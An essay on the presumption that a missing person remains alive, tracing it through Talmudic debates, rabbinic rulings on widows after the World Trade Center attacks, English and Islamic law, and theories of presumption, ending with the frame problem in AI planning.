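In Hadran's *Gittin 33*, Rabbi Yochanan says the ban protects children, since a woman who remarried without knowing of the cancellation would give birth to mamzerim. Resh Lakish says it protects wives from being left unable to remarry. The rabbis connect this disagreement to the size of the court. If two people are enough, as Rav Nachman held, the wife may never hear of the cancellation. If the husband needs three, as Rav Sheshet held, the news will spread and she will know she is still married.

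Rabbi Judah the Prince held that a husband who ignores the ban still cancels the divorce. Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel held that he does not, since otherwise the court's authority would mean nothing. In his view, the agent and the wife may rely on the husband's instructions until he cancels them properly.

This raises a difficulty, because under Torah law the cancellation works and the woman is still married. The rabbis answer that every man betroths a woman subject to the rabbis' consent, which they can withdraw to annul the marriage retroactively. Rabbi Judah once ruled such a cancellation valid, but reversed himself when Rabbi Perata raised the same point about the court's authority. Rav Nachman nevertheless followed Rabbi Judah's original view.

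Rabbi Judah and Rabban Shimon also disagreed about a husband who tells ten people to write a bill of divorce. Rabbi Judah let him cancel the instruction in front of only some of them. Rabban Shimon required all ten to be present. One explanation is that anyone absent would not know about the cancellation and might go ahead.

Rabbi Yoshiya of Usha once forced a husband to authorise a divorce, then told five elders to hide while they wrote it. The rabbis infer that he agreed with Rabban Shimon about the ban, because hiding would have been useless if the husband could cancel the divorce without finding any of the elders. They also infer that he agreed with Rabbi Judah about the group, because the elders could have scattered instead if the husband had needed to find all five together.

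## How long is a missing person presumed to be alive?

If a husband dies while an agent is carrying a bill of divorce to his wife, the bill is void, because only a living man can divorce. She is then a widow, and if he had no children, she is bound to his brother.

In the Mishnah, printed in Hadran's *Gittin 28*, an agent delivers a bill of divorce even if the husband was old or ill when the agent left him, because the agent presumes that the husband is still alive. By the same presumption, an Israelite woman married to a priest may go on eating teruma while he is overseas, and priests may offer a sin offering sent from abroad, although they may not offer one for a dead person. In the Steinsaltz Center's *Gittin Daf 28a*, Rashi explains that the husband was alive when last seen, so he is presumed to keep that status.

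Rava excluded from the presumption men who had reached eighty and men on their deathbeds, most of whom die. Abaye answered with a baraita that applies it even to a man of a hundred. The Talmud first treats this as a refutation, then suggests that a man who has lived so long has shown himself to be an exception. That defence of Rava fits poorly with mortality rates, which are much higher for men of a hundred than for men of eighty.

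According to Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Iyun in Gittin*, the eighteenth-century commentary *Penei Yehoshua* considered the presumption of life weaker than other presumptions because everyone eventually dies, but also stronger because most people who were alive when they left home are still alive some time later. That makes it partly an argument from majority, which would explain why it can free the wife to marry a stranger even though she was last known to be forbidden to all other men.

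### "He has died" and "he will die"

Abaye also pointed to a baraita that seems to contradict the Mishnah. In the baraita, a priest gives his wife a bill of divorce that takes effect one hour before his death, and she must stop eating teruma immediately in case he is about to die. Yet the Mishnah lets a priest's wife whose husband is overseas keep eating it, though he may already be dead.

Rabba suggested that the cases differ because a woman can easily do without teruma, whereas nobody could send a divorce from abroad if agents had to worry that the husband had died. This distinction fails because the Mishnah is lenient about teruma too. Rava answered that one must fear that a man will die, but not that he has already died.

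The distinction can't depend on which event is more likely, because Rava ignores the larger risk and takes the smaller one seriously. If a man has a 2 percent chance of dying in any year, the chance that he died during six months overseas is about 1 percent, and the chance that he will die within the next hour is about 2 in a million.

One explanation is that the first question is whether a change has happened, while the second is only when it will happen. The priest is certain to die, so if his wife were allowed to eat teruma until she heard of his death, she would be allowed to eat it during the forbidden hour. Rav Pappa had already objected to a similar argument, on the grounds that she might die first and never reach that hour.

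Ezekiel Landau, an eighteenth-century rabbi in Prague, argued more broadly that a presumption can be used to settle what is true now but not to predict the future. He was defending a ruling by Menachem of Joigny, a medieval French rabbi, that a young girl may not marry while her father is abroad, in case he betroths her to someone else. Landau's explanation covers this case, but the first explanation does not, because the father may never betroth her and so the question is still whether the change will happen.

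The Talmud's conclusion is less firm than Rava's starting position. It accepts that nobody worries that the husband has already died, but concludes that the early rabbis disagreed about whether to worry that he will die.

### The siege and the shipwreck

Danger alone does not end the presumption. Rabbi Elazar ben Perata taught that people in a besieged town, passengers on a ship in a storm and a man on trial for his life all count as alive. Once the town has fallen, the ship is lost or the man is on his way to execution, the strict rules for the living and the strict rules for the dead both apply.

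Suppose two husbands were on the lost ship, a priest married to an Israelite woman and an Israelite married to a priest's daughter. The priest's wife may eat teruma only while her husband is alive, and the priest's daughter only if hers has died. Under the ruling, neither may eat it. If both men drowned, the ruling wrongly bars the priest's daughter, and if both survived, it wrongly bars the priest's wife, but neither woman can eat teruma unlawfully.

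The rabbis also asked how final a death sentence is. In one version, Rav Yosef says that a Jewish court may still find grounds for acquittal on the way to the execution, but a man condemned by a foreign court counts as dead. Abaye objects that foreign judges take bribes. Rav Yosef replies that they do so only before sealing the verdict.

### What frees a missing man's wife?

A missing person is presumed to be alive until there is proof of death, no matter how much time has passed. In *Solving a grim Jewish quandary after the attacks* (Jewish Journal, 2011), Michael Broyde and Yona Reiss of the Beth Din of America, a rabbinical court in New York, list three ways to prove a death. A court may rely on physical evidence, a witness to the death, or certainty that the person was somewhere he could not have survived.

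The rabbis made the second way easier than in other cases by letting a court accept one witness, hearsay, or the word of the wife herself. But *Shulchan Arukh, Even HaEzer 17* (Sefaria) does not let a woman remarry because of a rumour in town. It also rejects the testimony of five women, including her mother-in-law and her husband's other wife, because it presumes that they are her enemies and might want her to lose him by remarrying while he is alive.

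Hadran's *Yevamot 121* covers the third way in a debate about a man who falls into water and does not come up. Rabbi Meir never lets the man's wife remarry on this evidence, and mentions a man who climbed out of a great cistern after three days. The Sages let her remarry if the water has a visible end, which Abaye takes to mean that someone standing in one place can see the shore on all four sides. An onlooker would have seen the man get out. If the water has no visible end, they don't let her remarry, because he may have come ashore somewhere else.

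Rabbi Judah the Prince told a story in support of the Sages. Two men were fishing in the Jordan when one went into a cave and could not find the way out after sunset. His friend waited, concluded that he had drowned and told the man's family. The man found the opening at sunrise and came home to find his family mourning him.

Rav Sheila, a Babylonian rabbi, once let a woman remarry after her husband went under in a lake whose far shore was out of sight. Rav wanted to excommunicate Rav Sheila, but Shmuel persuaded him to ask for an explanation first. Rav Sheila admitted that he had treated the lake like water whose shores are all visible because it was still, and had forgotten that waves could carry a man away.

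Most men who disappear at sea drown, and Jewish law normally follows what happens in most cases over an earlier status. The Tosafot explain that a significant minority survive and that the rabbis were stricter here because a mistake would lead to adultery. Nathan writes in *Preventing an Agunah Crisis in the Wake of the World Trade Center* that if the first husband returns, the woman must leave both men, and her children by the second are illegitimate. Even so, if a woman has already remarried after her husband was lost in endless water, the Talmud lets her stay with her new husband.

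Eliezer of Verdun, a medieval rabbi, argued that the Talmud forbids such a woman to remarry but doesn't say the ban is permanent. He let one remarry after her husband had been lost at sea for four years. YUTorah's *The Beth Din of America’s Handling of the World Trade Center Agunot* (2003) reports that Karo found no basis for this in the Talmud. Later authorities have used Eliezer's argument only to support decisions that also have other grounds, and they disagree about whether one, two or four years must pass.

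### The husbands in the World Trade Center

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Beth Din of America handled ten cases of women whose husbands were missing. *The World Trade Center Agunot* (Jachter, 2011) describes how Reiss spent months collecting telephone, subway and lift records. The first plane hit the North Tower at 8:46 a.m. and cut off every escape route from the ninety-second floor up, and nobody on those floors is known to have survived.

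One man had phoned his wife at 8:20 to say that he had reached his office above that floor. No record placed him there when the plane hit 26 minutes later. Zalman Nechemia Goldberg, an Israeli rabbinical judge whom the court consulted, ruled that one may presume he had stayed there. The presumption of continuing status usually keeps a missing husband legally alive, but in this case it helped prove that the man was dead. Goldberg's reasoning would not work for the South Tower, because many people left it after seeing the first plane hit the other building.

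Mendel Senderovic, a rabbi in Milwaukee, objected that if even a majority cannot free a missing man's wife to remarry, a presumption, which is weaker, cannot either. He still accepted the result, because most survivors would have contacted their families. Goldberg's ruling is easier to defend as an inference about office workers. Few of them leave within half an hour of arriving, and that fact supports the ruling better than a presumption about purity would.

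The court still had to show that the men could not have escaped. Ovadia Yosef, a former chief rabbi of Israel, compared those at or above the point of impact to a man who falls into a furnace, whom the Talmud counts as dead. A collapsing building is a harder case because the Talmud does not believe a wife who says her husband died in one unless she buried him. Jachter cites a First World War ruling by Abraham Isaac Kook about a soldier in a railway station buried under a mountain of earth. Kook reasoned that the Talmud had in mind collapses that people sometimes survive.

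Yosef also relied on two majorities: most people on those floors died, and rescuers would have found most survivors. The argument goes back to the case of a man who fell from a bridge onto ice and then into the water. If one man in five survives such a fall and one in five survives being swept away, only one in twenty-five survives both, provided the chances are independent. The Tosafot seem to reject this reasoning, because the Talmud forbids even the wife of a famous scholar to remarry, although most men lost at sea drown and people would usually hear if a scholar had survived. Isaac Elhanan Spector replied that the two majorities must arise together, as they did at the bridge. His reply reconciles the rulings, but the probability of survival is calculated the same way whether or not the majorities arise together.

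There was no evidence that one husband had gone to work that morning, but his MetroCard and lift records showed that he usually arrived a few minutes before the time of the attack. Laboratories then identified his remains by DNA, so the court did not have to rely on his routine alone.

The court eventually freed all the women, though in one case Yosef had advised it to wait a year first. In The Jewish Press' *New Book About Post-9/11 Agunos* (2026), Reiss says that a DNA identification satisfies Jewish law if its margin of error is below one in a thousand, though Shmuel Wosner wanted other evidence as well. Israeli officials described a stricter standard in December 2023, when rabbis declared six hostages in Gaza dead without seeing their bodies. Ynetnews' *This is how rabbis determined the death of 6 hostages* reports that standard as 100 percent certainty, not 99. But the rabbis relied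 on a combination of medical findings, intelligence and reports from released hostages, which cannot rule out every error.

### How English law arrived at seven years

English law took its seven-year limit from two statutes with narrower purposes. An act of 1604 made bigamy a felony, but exempted people whose spouse had been overseas for seven years, and people whose spouse had been absent within the kingdom for that long if they did not know the spouse was alive. The exemption protected them from punishment but did not make the second marriage valid.

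The Cestui Que Vie Act of 1666 concerned leases that lasted for the lifetime of a named person. The tenant lost the land when that person died, so he had good reason not to mention the death. If the person had been away for seven years and nobody could prove that he was alive, the court treated him as dead and the landlord got the land back. If he reappeared, the tenant could reclaim the land and the lost profits.

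In a land case of 1805, Lord Ellenborough cited both statutes by analogy, and courts gradually turned the seven years into a general presumption of death. The presumption depends on the missing person's silence, not on an estimate of how long missing people live, since most healthy adults easily survive seven years. Sachs J explained in *Chard v Chard* (1956) that it applies only if nobody has heard from the person, someone would have expected to, and proper inquiries have failed. Mr Chard's first wife was last known to be alive in 1917, and he spent most of the time between then and his remarriage in 1933 in prison. Nobody would have expected to hear from her, so the presumption did not apply. The judge found that she had probably still been alive when he remarried, and that the second marriage was therefore void.

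In *Watson v England* (1844), the High Court of Chancery thought that easier travel was making the old presumption untenable. At about the same time, Moses Sofer, a leading Hungarian rabbi, argued that post offices and newspapers made it safer to conclude that a silent husband was dead. Both had a point, since modern transport and communication make it easier for people to disappear but also easier for them to write home. Rabbis have used Sofer's argument only alongside others, because on its own it would nearly abolish the Talmud's rule about endless water.

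### Dead, but since when?

Presuming that someone is dead does not establish when he died, a difficulty that also arose with the pool found short of water. Matthew King went to America in 1807 and was never heard from again. A claimant to his land had to sue within twenty years of his death. According to the American case *Clarke v. Canfield*, the claimant sued more than twenty years after the seven years of absence began, but less than twenty after they ended. The claim was in time if King died in 1814 and too late if he died in 1807. In *Nepean v Doe d Knight* (1837), the Exchequer Chamber held that the law presumes the death but not its date, so the claimant lost.

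*Re Phené's Trusts* (1870) applied this to an inheritance. A man died in January 1861 and left money to his nephews and nieces. One nephew had gone to America, stopped writing home in 1858, and deserted from the American navy in June 1860. He was about thirty, and his uncle died only seven months after the desertion. The court still required those claiming his share to prove that he had outlived his uncle, and they could not. In 1945 a judge in the House of Lords said that such a result admits the problem can't be solved rather than solving it.

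The reasoning behind the rule is sound up to a point. Seven years of silence are good evidence that a man is dead now, but they fit a death in the first month as well as one in the last. The exact date matters less if the seven years had already passed before the event in question. In a 1937 High Court of Australia case, Evatt J was willing to presume that a woman's first husband had died before her second wedding, because by then he had been missing for seven years.

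English judges also refused to presume that life continues. In *R v Lumley* (1869), a woman had left her husband in 1843 and married another man in 1847, too soon for the seven-year exemption. The trial judge told the jury to presume that the first husband was still alive. The appeal court quashed her conviction, holding that whether he was alive was a question of fact. If he had been healthy the day before the second wedding, a jury could hardly doubt that he was alive at the time of the wedding, but if he had been dying, it might well refuse to infer that he was. Rava had wanted a similar exception for dying men. In 1881 the California Supreme Court cited *Lumley* in discussing a bigamy case where the presumption of innocence conflicted with the presumption of life. According to one textbook, the two presumptions cancel out and the jury decides on the facts.

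The Presumption of Death Act 2013, which applies in England and Wales, largely ends the refusal to name a date of death. The court must declare a missing person dead if it is satisfied that he has died or that nobody has known him to be alive for seven years. *missing presumed dead*, a guide by the law firm Withers, notes that the declaration must include a date and time of death, which can decide whether his estate receives a legacy. If the only evidence is seven years without news of him, the court must date his death to the end of that period.

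### A presumption that protects but does not acquire

Islamic jurists call the presumption of continuity *istishab*. A missing man was certainly alive when he left, and doubt does not remove certainty, so he counts as alive until someone proves his death or he would be very old.

Jurists of the Hanafi school, one of the four main schools of Sunni law, hold that the presumption of istishab can defeat a claim but cannot establish one. Al-Marghinani's *Hidaya*, a twelfth-century Hanafi manual, applies this rule to a missing man's property. His heirs may not divide his estate, because he already owned it when he left. But if his father dies while he is away, the presumption cannot make him an heir, because he would be gaining new property. The judge sets his share aside. If he comes back, he takes it, and if a judge declares him dead, it goes to his father's other heirs. The Shafi'i school is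 usually said to accept istishab for both purposes, so he would count as alive for the inheritance too.

The Hanafi result is close to that in *Phené*, where the missing nephew's estate also got nothing. The English court based its decision on who had to prove the date of death, and the Hanafis based theirs on the purpose of a presumption. Jewish law makes a different exception for property. According to Yeshivat Har Etzion, the Tosafot hold that if a captive's heir is a small child, the court will not let a relative manage the captive's land, because the captive may have died and the land may already belong to the child.

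### Who bears the cost of a mistake?

Suppose a childless man born in 1980 was last known to be alive on 1 March 2010. His father died in 2013, and nobody ever learns what happened to the son. Without other evidence, an English court must find that the son died at the end of 1 March 2017. He therefore counts as having outlived his father, and his estate can inherit. Under *Phené*, his estate could not have inherited without proof that he outlived his father, and under Hanafi law his share would go to the father's other heirs.

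His wife's position varies even more. In England the declaration ends her marriage. Classical Hanafi jurists made her wait until his contemporaries had died or he would have reached an age such as ninety, which would be in 2070. The Maliki school lets a judge free her after four years and a mourning period of four months and ten days. In British India, a 1939 statute let Muslim wives seek to end the marriage after four years. Jewish law sets no date on which she becomes free.

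The 2013 Act puts much of the risk on the missing person. If he comes back, a court can correct the record, but his marriage stays dissolved. Broyde and Reiss give the example of Tom Gordy, an uncle of President Jimmy Carter. American officials declared him dead while he was a prisoner of the Japanese during the Second World War, and he came home to find that his wife had married someone else.

The Hanafi rule protects the missing man's property and marriage, but his relatives must wait to inherit and his wife must wait to remarry. Waiting can harm even a wife who does not want to remarry. Mondoweiss' *No body, no death certificate* (2026) reports that women in Gaza whose husbands are missing or buried under rubble cannot access bank accounts, aid or custody rights without death certificates.

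Jewish law makes the wife wait largely to protect her and her children from the consequences of a mistaken remarriage. One rabbi whom Jachter quotes compared a judge in these cases to a man who runs from a lion and meets a bear, since he fears being strict as much as being lenient. The judge's task is easier if the missing spouse is a woman, because only a rabbinic decree bars a man from taking a second wife. The Beth Din of America therefore let husbands remarry if their wives had been in a part of the World Trade Center where most people died.

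## Does the presumption establish a fact or only tell people how to act?

When a ship is lost at sea, the passengers' families follow both the strict rules for the living and the strict rules for the dead. Nobody is both alive and dead, so this ruling only tells the families what to do and cannot describe the passengers. Before the ship is lost, however, the law presumes that the passengers are alive, and this could be a claim of fact. A court that refuses to let a passenger's wife remarry might be concluding that he is alive, or it might only be leaving her marital status unchanged until somebody knows more.

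Yeshivat Har Etzion describes this as a choice between extending the facts and freezing the verdict. On either view the presumption is a legal device, not evidence. If judges extend the facts, they must proceed as though those facts were true and accept everything that follows from them. Freezing the verdict only keeps an earlier ruling in force, so judges can leave related questions open, but they may end up with two rulings that cannot both be right. Four disputes concern cases where this could happen.

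### Forbidden, but is it impure?

Shmuel required a slaughterer to examine an animal's windpipe and gullet after cutting them. Suppose he does not, and nobody can now tell whether he cut them properly. By Rav Huna's rule, the meat stays forbidden to eat because the animal was forbidden while it was alive. But an animal that died without proper slaughter is also a *neveila*, a carcass that makes anyone who carries it impure. If a man carries this meat home, is he impure?

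In Sefaria's text, Rabbi Elazar son of Rabbi Yannai rules that nobody may eat the meat but that it does not convey impurity. A baraita rules that it is a carcass and conveys impurity. The Talmud explains that they disagree about how to apply Rav Huna's rule. On one view, the animal keeps its forbidden status, and since it is now dead, it is a carcass in every respect. On the other, the presumption covers the prohibition but not impurity, because a living animal is not impure.

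Rabbi Elazar's ruling doesn't match either possible outcome of the slaughter. If the slaughter was valid, the meat is permitted and pure, and if it was invalid, the meat is forbidden and impure. He calls the animal a treifa, which would make sense if it had been slaughtered properly but had a fatal defect. Nobody suspects a defect, so he seems to use the term to mean that the animal is forbidden but not impure. He keeps each of the animal's earlier statuses separately, while the baraita treats the slaughter as having failed and accepts both consequences.

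### A mother and her daughter

In a Mishnah in Hadran's *Ketubot 13*, people see a woman "talking" with a man they do not recognise, which Rav Assi, a Talmudic rabbi, took as a euphemism for sex. They ask her who he is, and she says he is a priest. His identity matters because a woman who has slept with a man of flawed lineage, such as a mamzer, may not marry a priest. Rabban Gamliel and Rabbi Eliezer believe her. Rabbi Yehoshua presumes the man was of flawed lineage until she proves otherwise.

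The Mishnah then repeats the dispute for an unmarried woman who is pregnant. Rav Assi explained that the first case concerns the woman's own right to marry a priest, and the second concerns her daughter's. According to The Jewish Press' *Tethered To The Mother*, a different Rabbi Elazar, a younger colleague of Rabbi Yochanan, thought that even Rabban Gamliel would permit only the mother. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Ha-makhshir Ba, Makhshir Be-vita* explains Rabba's reason for this view. The mother could have married a priest before she met this man, so she has an earlier status to keep. Her daughter's status has been in doubt since birth, so she has no earlier status to rely on.

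Here too, either the man was fit and the mother and her daughter may both marry priests, or he was unfit and neither may. Permitting the mother but not the daughter makes sense only if the presumption tells people how to act without establishing a fact. The accepted law permits both women, which seems to favour the view that the presumption does establish a fact. If we presume that the mother is still fit, the man must have been fit, and so his daughter must be fit too.

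But other arguments reach the same result. The Rosh thought the mother's definite claim about the man was enough without any presumption. The Tosafot held that a child normally takes on a parent's status. The Ra'a, a medieval Spanish commentator, counted the fetus as part of its mother's body, which may have the same effect. If the daughter has her own status, a court can permit her to marry a priest without deciding anything about her father.

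Rashi did not think a child takes on a parent's status in this way. He discussed the problem in the case of Yannai, a Hasmonean king and high priest. According to a rumour, enemies had captured Yannai's mother. That would have disqualified him from the priesthood, because the law assumes that captors rape the women they capture. Two witnesses said she had been a captive and two said she had not. Medieval commentators asked why the rabbis did not give Yannai the benefit of his mother's earlier status.

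Rashi answered that she had never come to court. If she had, and the judges had found her fit, they would have had to find her son fit as well. The *Tosefot ha-Rosh*, the Rosh's collection of glosses, objects that if a fit mother cannot have an unfit son, it should not matter whether she came. This objection is strong if the presumption is about what happened to her, since a later court appearance could not change that. Rashi's answer makes more sense if a presumption is something judges apply when a person needs a ruling, though even he thought that applying it to the mother would require them to find her son fit too.

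### Half an animal

The third case comes from a seventeenth-century collection of rulings that Avraham discusses. Someone slaughtered seven animals, and one of them turned out to have a perforated stomach. By then the animals had been cut up and the pieces mixed together. A customer had already bought one piece, and another piece from the same animal as the customer's was still in the mixture.

The rules about the ten butchers' shops give different answers for the two pieces. A piece that has left the group follows the majority, and six of the seven animals were sound. A piece that is still in its place counts as an even doubt and is forbidden. Authorities disagreed about what to do when both pieces came from one animal:

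| Authority | Piece already sold | Piece still in the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| David HaLevi Segal (the Taz) | Permitted | Permitted |
| His opponents | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| *Pri Chadash* | Permitted | Forbidden |

Segal started with the sold piece and reasoned that an animal cannot be only half treifa. His opponents used the same reasoning but started with the piece in the mixture. Hezekiah da Silva, the seventeenth-century author of *Pri Chadash*, applied each rule to its own piece. He wrote that anyone who ruled differently "knows nothing of the laws of prohibition and permission".

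If each of the seven was equally likely to be the defective one, there is a 6/7 chance, about 86 percent, that both pieces are kosher and Segal's ruling is right about both. Da Silva's ruling is certain to be wrong about one of them. If the animal was sound, someone throws away good meat, and if it was a treifa, the customer may eat forbidden meat. Caution can explain the ruling about the lost ship but not Da Silva's, because a cautious judge would forbid both pieces. Da Silva's ruling is reasonable only if the rules determine how people should treat each piece without establishing any fact about the animal.

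In *Shev Shema'tata*, Heller first defends da Silva by arguing that two rulings have to agree only when one doubt causes the other. If a man immerses in a pool of doubtful validity and a court presumes that the pool is valid, it cannot then declare him impure, because the only reason to doubt his purity was the doubt about the pool. But in the case of the two pieces of meat, neither piece makes the other forbidden, and the status of both depends on which animal had the defect.

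In the next chapter, Heller rejects da Silva's ruling and permits the whole animal. His proof is the case of the mother and daughter. Neither woman's fitness depends on the other's, since both depend on who the man was, yet the law gives them the same status. Heller concludes that a court should not give contradictory rulings about the same doubt.

Shkop answered that the daughter is fit because her mother's status extends to her, as though she had been part of her mother before the doubt arose. Otherwise, he would have permitted the mother and forbidden the daughter. He supported this with a Talmudic case about a priest's son whose mother may have been a divorcee. The father is a fit priest either way, so he needs no ruling from a court, yet his status still helps his son. Heller's proof is therefore not conclusive, because a parent's status can help a child even when there are no rulings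 to reconcile. But the case does not show that a court may contradict itself, since there is no ruling on the father to contradict.

### Cheese from a defective cow

The Tosafot raise the fourth case while discussing the woman who finds menstrual blood after handling pure food. Suppose a farmer makes cheese from a cow's milk in March, slaughters her in June and finds a hole in her stomach. Milk from a treifa is forbidden, so it matters whether the hole was already there in March. The rabbis held that a treifa cannot live more than a year, so the cow must have been sound the previous June. If one may presume she stayed sound as long as possible, the cheese is permitted.

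The Tosafot do not permit the cheese on this basis. In the Hebrew text printed by the Steinsaltz Center, they argue that nobody had established that the cow was sound at the time, so she had no earlier status to preserve. They find support in the rabbis' search for a source for the majority rule. One proposed source is the red heifer, which priests burn whole and so cannot cut open to check for defects. The rabbis inferred that the priests rely on most cows being healthy. That inference would fail if the priests could presume that this heifer had stayed sound. The Tosafot conclude that permitting the cheese would need further study.

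Yeshivat Har Etzion connects their position with the view that presumptions preserve rulings, since a ruling has to exist before anyone can preserve it. A presumption about facts would require only that the cow was once healthy, even if people worked this out later.

But people had been drinking this cow's milk all along, and were entitled to, because most cows are healthy. That could count as a ruling in the cow's favour, made at the time and not in hindsight. If so, someone who thinks that presumptions preserve rulings could also permit the cheese. The Tosafot may have thought that a status based only on a majority was too weak to preserve, which would fit their use of the red heifer.

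### Do the two sides disagree about the facts?

Avraham thinks neither Heller nor Shkop believed that an earlier status reveals the facts. He reports that some people describe their dispute differently, saying that for Heller a presumption shows what happened, while for Shkop it only guides conduct. But Heller applied the same argument to majorities, fixed mixtures and presumptions. If he had been talking about evidence, he would have had to discuss each separately, because they are not equally informative. The rule about fixed things, for example, treats a 6/7 chance as an even one.

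On Avraham's reading, Heller objects to rulings that are certain to be wrong, perhaps because they might make the court look ridiculous, or perhaps because he thought a ruling should at least have a chance of being true. Shkop accepts such rulings, except when settling one doubt removes the other, as with the pool and the man who immersed in it. Both therefore leave the facts uncertain and allow a presumption to have some consequences beyond the thing it directly concerns, but they disagree about how far those consequences go.

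This reading fits the mother and daughter and the seven animals well. It can also explain the baraita about the unexamined slaughter, since one can treat an animal as unslaughtered for every purpose without believing that the slaughter failed. Shkop can easily accept Rabbi Elazar's ruling, but it is difficult for Heller, because the food ban and the impurity both depend on whether the slaughter was valid. Heller could reply that the law does not follow Rabbi Elazar.

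The cheese is harder to explain. The hole could have appeared before or after the milking without contradiction, so a rule against contradictions does not help us choose. Avraham's principle that a change of status requires a reason seems to favour permitting the cheese, because the cow was certainly sound at one time and nothing shows that she had changed by March. If the Tosafot are right to hesitate, the principle needs a further condition, such as that people knew about the earlier status while it lasted.

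### One prohibition or two?

Yeshivat Har Etzion uses the same distinction to explain why medieval authorities disagreed about whether a status carries over from one prohibition to another. In one of its examples, a man who was impure from a corpse may later have touched a dead rodent. Having touched a corpse does not suggest that he touched a rodent, so a presumption about facts cannot carry his impurity over. A presumption about rulings might, because the ruling would be "impure" in both cases.

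Rav Huna's animal is a problem for this explanation. It was forbidden for one reason while it was alive and would be forbidden for another after its death. If presumptions are about facts, the first prohibition should not support the second. But under this explanation, the baraita that declares the animal a carcass is the one that presumes facts, so the same view seems to support the presumption in one dispute and exclude it in the other.

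Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Chezkat Eino Zavu'ach* explains Rashba's solution. He thought a living animal is forbidden both because it is alive and because nobody has slaughtered it. The first reason ends when the animal dies, but the second continues unless the slaughter was valid, so the presumption stays within a single prohibition. His view also gives the presumption in the baraita a fact to preserve, that the animal has not been properly slaughtered. If we presume this is still true after its death, the animal is a carcass and conveys impurity.

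The Tosafot found evidence for this additional prohibition in the laws of Yom Kippur. A new prohibition generally cannot apply to food that is already forbidden, so a person who eats meat from a carcass on Yom Kippur does not also violate the ban on eating that day. The Tosafot thought this applied even if the animal became a carcass after the fast had begun, because an unslaughtered animal is forbidden from birth.

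This argument may have a problem. If an animal is forbidden from birth because nobody has slaughtered it, then by the same rule the ban on eating from a living creature should never apply to it. The Ritzva, a twelfth-century Tosafist, disagreed with the Tosafot over this. Rashba's solution depends on a prohibition that not everyone accepted. Without that prohibition, Rav Huna's rule seems to require Rashi's suggestion that a status can pass from one prohibition to another.

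### When the doubt is about the law

*Mishneh LaMelekh* does not allow the presumption to settle a doubt about the law itself, and Akiva Eiger agreed. Suppose authorities cannot decide whether a particular leg deformity makes an animal a treifa. If a cow had healthy legs until an injury last week caused this deformity, her earlier status would permit her meat. A calf born with the same deformity has no earlier status, so the strict default would forbid it. A court could rule this way on both animals without deciding whether the deformity makes an animal a treifa.

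Da Silva gave different rulings for two pieces of one animal, so he should have no objection to such a court. Avraham infers that authorities who do object expect a presumption to settle a doubt, at least for legal purposes, and not just to give an instruction for the case at hand.

He also suggests two explanations that do not depend on what happens in later cases. The first uses a Talmudic saying that opposing opinions can both be "the words of the living God". If both opinions about the deformity are true, there is no single unknown answer for a presumption to supply. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the reason *Mishneh LaMelekh* gives, that an earlier status cannot reveal what Moses was taught at Sinai. That reason depends on Moses having been taught one answer that people no longer know.

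The second explanation is that a presumption preserves what existed before the doubt, whereas a doubt about the law has existed since the Torah was given. Leaving things as they were therefore means leaving the law in doubt, and people should follow the ordinary rules for doubt. The farmer might find this less convincing, since nobody had any doubts about his cow until last week. Avraham thinks da Silva might accept the explanation, so someone can exclude doubts about the law from the presumption and still regard presumptions purely as rules of conduct.

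### A rule for proceeding

The Israeli philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit took up a similar question in "On Presumption" (1983), mainly with secular law in mind. *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) quotes her view that presumption rules are "concerned not so much with ascertaining the facts as with proceeding on them". The rules are for people who don't have enough information to establish a fact but can't suspend judgment, because they have to act and their decision depends on it.

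She writes such a rule as Pres(*P*, *Q*), where *P* is the fact that triggers the presumption and *Q* is the fact presumed. From the rule and *P* together, one may conclude that *Q* is presumed, written Pres *Q*, but not that *Q* is true. For the agent carrying a bill of divorce, *P* is that the husband was alive when the agent left him, and *Q* is that he is alive now. The agent may deliver the bill without believing *Q*, though evidence that the husband has died would defeat the presumption.

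Rashi's answer about King Yannai fits this account well, because he holds that the mother's earlier status has no effect on her son until a court needs to rule about her. Ullmann-Margalit also makes a point that parallels Avraham's objection to Maimonides. She argues that the need to decide is not a reason to decide one way rather than another, so each rule needs a further justification. That justification may be that the presumed fact is likely, that one kind of mistake is morally worse, or that the rule makes for a good procedure. Avraham's idea that a change of status requires a reason is closest to the procedural justification.

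Her formula does not resolve the dispute between Heller and Shkop. Let *Q* be the claim that the mother is fit to marry a priest. If *Q* is true, the man was fit, and so is the daughter. But we cannot tell from Pres *Q* alone whether to presume that the daughter is fit too. That requires a further rule about whether people must also presume what follows from a presumption. Heller accepted that they must when the doubts have a common source, and Shkop did not.

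Engel argues in *Dr Livingstone, I Presume?* (2021) that presuming is neither purely practical nor purely a matter of belief. His main example is the journalist Henry Morton Stanley, who in 1871 greeted an elderly white man in a central African village as Dr Livingstone. Stanley had good reason to think he was right, but he decided to speak before he was sure and was ready for the man to correct him.

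This describes many behavioural presumptions quite well. A judge who rejects a borrower's claim to have paid early has some reason to think it false, and will change his mind if witnesses testify that they saw the payment. It is less accurate for the man who enters the cave to cool off, because his earlier purity is no evidence about whether he touched the corpse. Engel's example of the presumption of innocence is closer to the cave case, since a court presumes that the accused is innocent regardless of the evidence it may have.

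## How do AI systems represent the assumption that things stay as they were?

Computer programs that plan actions also have to rely on facts that nobody has rechecked. Starting in the 1960s, researchers tried to describe the world to such programs in formal logic, so that a program could deduce the results of an action. They found that describing what each action changes was not enough, because the program could not deduce from this that everything else stayed the same.

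John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this difficulty the frame problem in 1969. They wanted to prove that someone who looks up a friend's number and dials it will talk to the friend. They could not complete the proof until they assumed that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number in the phone book.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two formulas. One states that painting an object gives it the new colour, and the other states that moving an object puts it in the new position. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden, the formulas imply that it is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because neither rules out that moving it changed its colour. The obvious remedy is to add a "frame axiom", which states that moving an object does not change its colour.

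The trouble is the number of such axioms. Suppose a household robot keeps track of four facts: the colour of a box, the position of the box, whether a lamp is on and whether a door is open. It has four actions, each of which changes one fact. There are sixteen action-fact pairs, so the programmer needs four axioms for the changes and twelve for what stays the same. A fifth fact that no action affects, such as the temperature, would need four more. With 1,000 facts and 100 actions that each change two of them, the programmer needs 200 axioms for the changes and 99,800 for what stays the same.

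Brachman and Levesque (2005) estimate that the number of rules needed to state what each action leaves unchanged is about twice the number of actions times the number of facts, since true facts have to stay true and false ones false. Their examples include the rule that an object keeps its colour when Canada elects a new Prime Minister. A cook who leaves her lentils for an hour does not go through a list of everything that failed to affect them.

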